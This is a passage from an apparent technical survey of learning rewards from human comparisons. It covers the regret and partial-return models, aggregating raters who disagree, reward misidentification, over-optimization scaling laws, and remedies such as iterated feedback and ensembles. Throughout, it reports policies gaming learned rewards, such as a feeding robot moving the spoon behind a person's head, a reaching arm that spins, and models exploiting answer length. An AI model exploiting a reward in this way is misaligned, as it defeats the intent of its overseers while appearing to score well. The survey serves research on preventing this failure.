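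These results come from one small game whose rewards the participants had just learned, so they don't show that people also judge by regret when they watch a robot arm or compare two answers from a language model. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. They did make the best route hard to find in most parts of their game, so the model did well even though the game didn't fully meet this assumption.

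### Why regret makes the best policy easier to identify

Knox and colleagues also prove that when people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are always enough to identify the optimal policies, even if people never make a mistake in comparing clips. A clip has zero regret if it contains only optimal actions, and positive regret otherwise. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore the ones with only optimal actions, and a program can work out the optimal policies from them.

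Partial return offers no such guarantee. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of x or 0, people who judge by partial return without error give the same answers whether x is 1.5 or 10. People who judge by regret prefer the sure 1 to both clips of the gamble if x is 1.5, but if x is 10 they prefer both clips to the sure 1, including the clip in which the gamble yields 0.

Comparisons based on partial return can fail to determine the discount factor, as well as a constant added to every step's reward. When each clip is a single step, as in most RLHF for language models, the discount factor doesn't affect partial return, so the comparisons contain no information about it. Regret does depend on the discount factor, because V\* includes discounted future rewards.

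But regret has this advantage because it requires more of the person. To say that the losing gamble was the right decision, someone must already have weighed the odds and the stakes. Such a comparison resembles a demonstration, since it shows the program which behaviour was nearer to optimal. If the person is wrong about what is optimal, the guarantee no longer applies.

The regret model also makes fitting harder. To test a candidate reward function, a program needs that candidate's V\*, so it has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each one, as in learning from demonstrations. Knox and colleagues avoid most of this work by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each feature they produce. The best policy in the set for a candidate reward then gives a quick estimate of V\*. The estimate can be too low if the set contains no good policy for that reward.

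### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

Most programs assume that people judge by partial return, and many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what such a program learns if people actually judge by regret.

Both models add up some number over the steps of each clip and put the difference between the totals into the same formula. Under partial return that number is the reward. Under regret it is the optimal advantage,

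A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. A program that fits step values to regret-based answers therefore learns the advantage, whatever its designers call it. In the charger example without the coin, the true reward is −1 for every step. The program instead learns 0 for a step towards the charger and −2 for a step away, because a step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it.

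If the program learns the advantages exactly, mistaking them for rewards does no harm. The robot can always get 0 by taking the best action and can never do better, so the optimal policies stay the same, whatever discount factor is then used. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with V\* as the potential. Learning is also faster, because the robot finds out immediately whether a step was good. In tests on small grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one.

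The fitted rewards can all be too high or too low by the same amount, because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. The program may learn 1.5 for a step towards the charger and −0.5 for a step away. Pacing back and forth then earns 1 for every two steps, and without discounting the robot will pace forever instead of charging. If the rewards are too low, a patrol robot that should never stop would look for a way to end its patrol.

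Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared a program that used the fitted advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted which program would do better, based on whether the robot could earn a positive total by returning to the same place and whether the task should end.

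One partial remedy is to let some clips continue after the task is over, when nothing happens and every reward is 0. This gives the program a fixed point of comparison and reduces the error in the constant. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because the constant doesn't affect which action that is, and it also makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. Contrastive preference learning uses the same assumption to learn a policy directly.

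An advantage function is still a poor substitute for a reward if the environment changes. Suppose someone builds a wall between the robot and its charger. The learned values are still 0 for trying to step towards the charger and −2 for stepping away. Pushing against the wall forever adds up to 0, while any detour adds up to −2 or less, so the robot keeps pushing. With the true reward of −1 per step, it would go around the wall. A program that learns an advantage function may therefore solve preference-based apprenticeship learning in one environment without solving preference-based inverse reinforcement learning.

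Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. RLHF usually treats each answer as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though the conversation continues. This would be a mistake if raters judged only an answer's immediate reward, because a clarifying question may be of little use by itself but improve everything that follows. If raters judge by regret, they have already taken the rest of the conversation into account, and the program can safely pick the answer with the highest score. The code is the same under both interpretations. The regret interpretation makes the method more coherent, but only if raters can foresee where a conversation is going.

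### Changing how people answer

A researcher can try to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. They taught everyone the same rewards and tried to change how people turned those rewards into answers, rather than what people wanted.

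One method displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. This isn't possible in practice, because computing these numbers requires the reward function that the program is supposed to learn. Another method taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice. The third changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

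| Method | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in the same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in one game, compare in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Change the question | 9 | slightly | not reliably |

The third row shows a follow-up in which people learned the method with the delivery van and then compared clips of a spaceship. Calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was probably too tiring, since the people trained to do it reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

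Better agreement with a model usually led to better learned rewards. The exception was in the delivery game, where people taught to use partial return followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return described above.

A last experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. With this randomness, regret differs from the change in expected return, G + V\*(end) − V\*(start), which is higher when the van gets lucky. To encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question had no reliable effect on how closely their answers followed this measure, but it unintentionally moved them significantly towards regret.

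The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, with each person giving dozens. A few unusual participants could therefore have had a large effect, especially in the groups of nine or ten. Even so, the results suggest that people's comparisons don't simply reflect what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers once they believed they were training a program, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. In 2025, Buyl and colleagues found that raters have much discretion in applying instructions such as "choose the more harmless answer", and that they use it differently from one another.

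### Which step was responsible?

Even when we know what people are judging, the program has to work out which steps made the difference, because a comparison covers a whole clip. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. Suppose a robot fills a cup too full, carries it down a corridor and spills some coffee at the end. Its owner prefers a run without a spill, but that preference doesn't show whether the fault was in the filling, the route or the last step.

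In Wirth and colleagues' terms, the person has to solve this problem when the utility is value-based, while a return-based utility avoids it by scoring only whole trajectories. With a reward-based utility, the program has to solve it by looking for values for individual steps that explain many comparisons at once. For example, if two runs differ only in that one took the stairs and the other the ramp, a preference between them must come from that difference. Comparisons of other runs can then show what the rest of the route is worth. This works only if the same kinds of steps appear in different combinations.

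When two trajectories pass through some of the same states, Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 algorithm divides the credit among the choices made in those states. A later version also assumes that every step contributes equally to the result. These assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed, but the second is false for many tasks. In the coffee example, most of the walk down the corridor had nothing to do with the spill.

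Partial return and regret also assign credit differently. Partial return places the penalty on the step where the coffee spills, while regret places it on the step where the robot overfilled the cup, if overfilling made a spill likely. The spill itself may then be just bad luck. A program that fits one model to answers based on the other will assign the penalty to the wrong step.

Both models assume that the person's evaluation is a sum over steps, which is wrong for an owner who forgives one spill but not two. The assumption can also fail when the person knows something the robot doesn't. An owner may object to a noisy step only when a baby is asleep in the next room, but a robot with no information about the baby can't distinguish the two cases. How people remember a clip can also matter, for instance if they give more weight to the ending. In 2023, Kim and colleagues proposed a model that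 allows for this by using a weighted sum, in which each step's reward can depend on what came before. The model is more flexible, but ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the present.

### Different starting points

Credit assignment is particularly hard when two trajectories start in different states. Suppose robot A starts 2 steps from its charger, takes a step away and a step back, and so ends where it began. Robot B starts 10 steps away and takes two steps straight towards the charger. Someone may prefer A's clip because A is nearly there, or B's because B behaved better. Four ways of judging give three different predictions:

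| What the person judges | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards in the clip | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| rewards in the clip plus prospects at the end | −4 | −10 | 99.8% |
| the same, minus prospects at the start | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| mistakes (regret, lower is better) | 2 | 0 | 12% |

In 2017 Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between clips with different starting points. Christiano and colleagues' method accepts such clips, but only by assuming that people ignore the difference. Wirth and colleagues' survey suggested taking the value of the starting state into account and using the advantage function, as the regret model does. The last two rows show that subtracting the prospects at the start gives minus the regret when no chance is involved.

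The formula gives the program a consistent way to interpret such comparisons, but it solves the problem only if people make the same correction when they answer. Knox and colleagues' 2022 data don't show whether they do, because the analysis combined the values of the starting and final states into a single change. Someone who cared about where the van ended up but only half corrected for where it started would have shown a similar pattern. The 2025 study of influencing people doesn't answer the question either, because it assumed pairs with the same starting state.

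### When a single utility does not exist

Partial return and regret both assume that a person's answers depend on some reward function. A utility function can represent someone's preferences between trajectories only if those preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two trajectories, the person considers at least one as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. These conditions are enough when the number of trajectories is finite, because the person can rank them all, with ties, and a program can number them in that order. Even when every trajectory has a utility, chance can cause policies to beat one another in a cycle.

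Economists have long questioned completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its standard form in the 1940s, had doubts about it, and in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it. A set of utility functions can often represent incomplete preferences. The person then clearly prefers A to B only if every function in the set ranks A above B.

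A small improvement can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. Suppose a customer can't choose between a fast delivery route and a safe one. If the customer is indifferent, making the fast route one second faster should lead them to choose it. If they still can't choose, the routes are incomparable to them.

Experiments on ordinary choices suggest that people who decline to choose often do so because the options conflict. Tversky and Shafir found in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022) that people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. If this also holds for raters, forcing them to answer adds some of the noise that preference-learning programs must account for.

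Wirth and colleagues listed incomparability as an open problem in 2017 and suggested a utility with several dimensions. Simone Drago and three colleagues worked this out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). People can give any of the four answers that Wirth and Fürnkranz defined in 2013, including "incomparable". Each trajectory has one utility for each of d objectives, such as speed and safety, and δ is the list of differences between the two trajectories. Each answer gets a score:

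| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| first better | half the sum of the differences in δ |
| second better | minus half that sum |
| equally good | α |
| incomparable | γ · √d · (standard deviation of δ) + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The parameters α and β set how readily the person says "equally good" and "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly conflict between the objectives affects those two answers. With a single objective and without those two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

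For two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.7, the model gives these probabilities:

| Difference in speed, safety | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| +4, −4 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| −4, +4 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |

The last column also shows why the model is hard to fit. When the recorded answer is "incomparable", the penalty is small at (+4, −4) and (−4, +4) but much larger halfway between them, at (0, 0). The Bradley–Terry penalty is convex in the difference in utility, so it can't rise between two low points like this. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases can have a convex penalty for all four answers.

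As a result, a program that adjusts the utilities step by step may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The error of the best solution shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. For a solution that is only locally best, the guarantee includes an additional error, which grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues found a way to reach the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave the case of three or more objectives open.

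How much the comparisons reveal depends on the number of objectives. If the comparisons are varied enough and each utility is a weighted sum of known features, unlimited data always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one separately, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. The policies the program finds by weighting these learned objectives are still sensible compromises between the true ones, but it may miss some of the more extreme compromises. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets fit the data equally well, so the program couldn't, for instance, tell speed, safety and quietness from certain mixtures of the three.

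The theory also requires someone to specify the number of objectives. With four or more, no value of γ can both satisfy the basic requirements and ensure that people are more likely to prefer a trajectory that is better on every objective than to call the pair incomparable. The paper tests the theory only in a simulated grid world, and it interprets "incomparable" as a conflict between objectives. Real raters also give that answer when a clip is unclear or they don't understand the question, so an interface would have to separate these cases before the theory could be applied to the answers.

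### Comparisons from people who disagree

When many people supply the comparisons, each person may have a utility function even though the group has none. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the program's data. The hidden context can be who is answering, or which criterion a rater is using, if the same rater sometimes rewards helpfulness and sometimes caution. They show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data implicitly ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

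For example, suppose an office is choosing between 66°F, 70°F and 76°F. Sixty per cent of the staff like 66°F best, then 70°F, then 76°F. The other 40% like 70°F best, then 76°F, then 66°F. The program compares all three pairs equally often with random members of staff, who answer without error:

| Temperature | Wins against the other two, on average | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F | 60% | 1.24 |
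| 70°F | 70% | 1.55 |
| 76°F | 20% | 0 |

The fitted utility is highest for 70°F, although 60% of the staff prefer 66°F to it. The program predicts that only 42% do. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong, so the option with the most wins gets the highest utility. 70°F has the most because everybody prefers it to 76°F.

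If nobody had asked about 76°F, the program would have ranked 66°F first. The order of 66°F and 70°F therefore depends on which other options people compared, even though nobody's opinion of either temperature has changed. The Borda result also requires people to compare every pair equally often, which rarely happens when a changing policy supplies the trajectories.

The method from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* would instead choose the unbeaten policy, which always sets the thermostat to 66°F because that temperature beats each alternative with 60% of the votes. Neither answer is clearly right, because the comparisons don't show how much anyone cares. 70°F is better if the majority only slightly prefers 66°F and the minority can't work at that temperature, but 66°F is better if the majority cares a great deal and the minority hardly at all.

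Pooling can also fail in other ways. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that reward learning with the Bradley–Terry model can go against even a preference that everyone shares. This requires either a reward function too restricted to rank the options freely or an uneven selection of comparisons. It can't happen under the conditions of the office example, because an option that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences, so a program may satisfy the majority and ignore a minority.

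One response is to stop giving each option a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of utilities for each option, so that a wide spread can indicate hidden disagreement. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, treat the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. Their method learns a set of policies, none of which can be improved for one group without making it worse for another. In the office, 66°F and 70°F would both belong to this set, but 76°F would not, because everyone prefers 70°F. The thermostat can still have only one setting at a time, and the comparisons don't determine whether it should be 66°F or 70°F.

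## Why a well-fitted utility function can still produce the wrong behaviour

A program can learn a bad policy even when a person's comparisons follow a single utility function and the program predicts them almost perfectly. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it is generally unclear how a utility function's loss on the comparisons relates to the quality of the resulting policy, because the policy depends on how the environment responds to actions, while the utility function doesn't.

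The loss is an average over the trajectories that people compared. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which changes the trajectories that occur. An error on a trajectory that was very rare in the data adds almost nothing to the loss, but it can determine the program's behaviour if it gives that trajectory the highest utility.

### One rare trajectory

Suppose the robot with the cup can also take a fourth route, D, through a laboratory that has to stay sterile. The comparisons come from early runs, in which the robot chose its routes roughly at random. The program has learned from them a value of 2 for each unit of speed and −3 for each spill, but it has learned nothing about the laboratory.

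| Route | Share of runs | Speed | Spills | Learned utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 39.9% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.1% | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | −10 |

The learned utility is wrong by 15 for route D and right for the others, so its average error over the runs is 0.015. If the owner answers without mistakes, the learned utility correctly predicts 99.7% of the comparisons between different routes. A test set of 300 such comparisons has about a 40% chance of not including D. But a program that maximizes the learned utility will take route D every time and get −10 instead of 4.

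Enough comparisons between D and the other routes would correct this mistake, but the early runs hardly ever produce one. This problem is therefore different from the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data.

### When a low error is enough

Let J(π) be a policy's expected true utility and Ĵ(π) its expected learned utility. The best policy is π\*, and the program chooses π̂ because it has the highest learned utility. The regret of π̂ is how much true utility it loses compared with π\*. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π\*),

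J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂))

The first bracket is how much the learned utility underestimates the best policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the chosen one. In the example they are 0 and 15, and the regret is 14.

Suppose that neither policy produces any trajectory more than C times as often as it occurs in the data. Each bracket is then at most C times the average error ε, so the regret is at most 2Cε. Low error therefore guarantees low regret if the data cover everything the program might end up doing. For a policy that always takes route D, C is 1,000, which guarantees only that the regret is at most 30.

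C can be very large in longer tasks. If a robot makes 20 choices between two actions, a random policy produces any particular sequence about once in a million runs. A policy that always follows one of these sequences has a C of about a million, so the average error would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful.

More data of the same kind may not help much. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the error of the best-fitting weights, measured only along the feature differences that appeared in the comparisons, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But they also construct a case with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average,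 however many comparisons there are.

Suppose people have compared A with B thousands of times but D with B only once, and D's true utility is 1 lower than B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, D wins that one comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the best fit places D above B, and the program chooses D. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, and further comparisons between A and B don't reduce it.

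### Accurate predictions, bad robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether this happens in practice on three simulated robot tasks. They started with policies trained on the true reward and added different amounts of noise to produce good and bad trajectories. A program compared these trajectories by their true returns, giving 52,326 comparisons for fitting a neural network. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward:

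| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Learned return: new policy / true-reward policy | True return: new policy / true-reward policy | Success: new policy / true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

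The third column shows that, in every task, the new policy earned more learned reward than the policy that did the task well, so reinforcement learning did not fail.

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a lower absolute distance. In front of the face, the two distances give the same ranking. But the signed distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth and keeps falling as the spoon moves further back, so the robot earned the most reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

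A robot meant to reach a target folded its arm and spun instead. The true reward depended only on distance to the target and effort, but the reward network also received joint angles and speeds. Tien and colleagues call such irrelevant inputs distractor features. Removing them greatly improved the policy but only slightly improved the network's accuracy on new comparisons. Across their experiments, accuracy predicted the policy's quality poorly, and some networks with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

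Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy, so nobody could correct the robot once it began to spin. Their results therefore don't show how often these failures would persist in a full Preference Problem Cycle, only that testing on more comparisons from the same source isn't enough to rule them out.

Language models have distractors too, and answer length is a well-known one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the damage from excessive optimization and may have made it worse. Removing one known distractor may leave the policy to exploit others.

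### Training a second policy on the finished reward

When people keep comparing new trajectories during training, the policy can turn out well even though the final reward function is poor. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) checked for this by freezing the finished reward function and using it to train a new policy from scratch. The paper calls the new policy the relearner and the original one the sampler, because the original supplied the trajectories for comparison.

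The test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The number of comparisons was fixed, while the sampler's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each training length produced ten learned reward functions, and five relearners were trained on each. Longer sampler training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good trajectories, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. The sampler had already made that transition using earlier versions of the reward function. A relearner starts with random movements and has only the final version, which may assign them badly wrong rewards. They did not find the same effect of longer training in their small grid worlds.

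They conclude that a method whose reward function can't train another policy hasn't really learned a reward function. At most, it learns a policy, using rewards as a training aid. In Wirth and Fürnkranz's terms from 2013, such a method has solved preference-based apprenticeship learning but not preference-based inverse reinforcement learning. This may be fine if the designer needs only that one policy, but not if the reward is supposed to work with a better learning algorithm or a different robot.

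A more recent test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with an imperfect reward function and uses feedback to repair it. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. Starting with an existing reward may help because it gives guidance where there is no feedback, although this test doesn't isolate that effect. In glucose monitoring, however, the new policy's performance got worse when it trained for many more steps than the method had used while repairing the reward. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for both.

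### Too much optimization

The route example shows why the amount matters. Suppose the robot's reference policy chooses routes as often as they occur in the data, and the program maximizes the learned utility with the same KL penalty as in RLHF. The formula for the best policy from the derivation of direct preference optimization then gives these results, with more optimization as the penalty's weight β gets smaller:

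| β | Probability of route D | Average learned utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.1% | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 3.87 | 3.55 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 4.14 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 4.99 | −9.81 |

At first the robot mainly switches from C to B, which is a real improvement. Later it switches from B to D, which makes its behaviour worse. The learned utility rises throughout, so the program cannot use it to detect the error.

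This rise and fall is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, who would have had to make a huge number of judgements. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one in each of 100,000 pairs, and used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

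They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gains and β how quickly they disappear (this β is not the penalty weight). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

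Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 above the mean then has a true reward 2 above the mean on average, and one that scores 8 above has a true reward 4 above. Half of each gain is noise, but the expected true reward still rises with the score. A fall requires something more, such as errors that are especially large among the highest-scoring answers, as in the extreme case of Route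 D.

Methods that train a policy directly from comparisons have the same problem, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. The 2024 study of direct methods found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of direct preference optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes. In direct methods, it can appear before training has completed one full pass through the comparisons.

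### How many comparisons does more optimization need?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple selection problem. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all the answers suitable. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so on average at most 2pM of these are suitable for a given prompt. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the average improvement over the reference policy satisfies

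improvement ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K, the allowed KL divergence, applies because a policy close to the reference can't strongly favour the best answers. The limit from M applies because the program has no data on answers that nobody compared, and the best of m normally distributed rewards grows only like √(2 log m). With p = 1%, the limit from M is 3.90σ for 100,000 comparisons and only 4.45σ for a million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly like log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing K by only about 2.3.

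An experiment tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment could not clearly separate the two. Both fitted far better than √M (80%) or M (57%). For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than the alternatives when the labels had no noise. Adding Bradley–Terry noise changed a third of the labels and made the fit slightly worse.

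The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, whereas a real reward model can learn about one answer from comparisons of similar ones. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers without training the language model, and no people took part. Still, the slow growth suggests that over-optimization will be hard to solve by collecting more comparisons without changing which answers people compare.

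### Collecting new comparisons during training

A more promising approach is to collect comparisons of the policy's current behaviour. If the robot begins to take route D, its owner will soon see it in the laboratory and object. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) formalises this idea with a separate error term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's current answers. More comparisons of the old kind can improve the fit on the old distribution, and comparisons closer to the policy's current answers can reduce the mismatch, but the theory doesn't determine how many of each to collect.

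Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy. After the first round, strong optimization pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even far from the initial policy. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained.

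Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the initial language model in every round also worked best. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy often could not recover from earlier over-optimization.

These findings qualify those of McKinney and colleagues. Restarting the policy means training a new one with each finished reward model, much like training a relearner, and this was the most reliable option here. Keeping the old comparisons probably helped, because they cover behaviour that the latest policy no longer produces. The new policy also started as a capable language model, which needs less guidance than a robot making random movements.

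Another option is to reuse old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current behaviour, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. This needs no new answers from people, but it can't add information the comparisons lack. If route D appears in only one of several hundred comparisons, weighting that comparison heavily makes the result depend heavily on a single answer.

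New comparisons help only if the people making them can recognize the problem. An owner who watches the robot but doesn't know that the laboratory has to stay sterile will keep preferring D. Wolf and colleagues' experiments also used the judge as the standard of success, so this kind of failure couldn't occur.

### Ensembles and pessimism

The remaining remedies work with the comparisons already collected. Pessimistic methods give less credit to behaviour whose utility is uncertain. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Suppose three models score two of the routes as follows:

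| Route | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 4.5, 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| D | 9, 5, 1 | 5 | 1 | −0.3 |

The mean still favours D because one model greatly overestimates it. The lowest score and the penalty for variance both favour B.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these three rules with five reward models and a larger gold model. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it.

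With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

McKinney and colleagues found that even averaging reward models can help. In a grid world where the program should stay in one of two rooms, single reward models sometimes gave absurdly high rewards to places the sampler rarely visited. Some relearners trained on single models did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse. When trained on the average of five models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because averaging made the absurd rewards smaller.

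Ensembles depend on their models making different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same comparisons, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. If every model in the route example counts only speed and spills, they will all give D a score of about 5, and there will be no disagreement to signal a problem. The same could happen in the feeding task, since all the models would be trained on few examples of a spoon behind a person's head. Wolf and colleagues found that combining the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but helped much more when they were larger.

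Zhu and colleagues' version of pessimism has a mathematical guarantee. It considers all the weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well and judges each policy by the worst of them:

pessimistic value of π = the minimum, over all plausible weights w, of the average of w·(φ(π) − v)

φ(π) is the list of features of the policy's action, and v is a fixed reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. In the case with A, B and D, thousands of comparisons establish how B compares with A, while a single one leaves D's value wide open. Measured against A, the pessimistic value of D is therefore low, and the program chooses B. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action case, where trusting the best fit always loses at least 0.1 on average, the loss from the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

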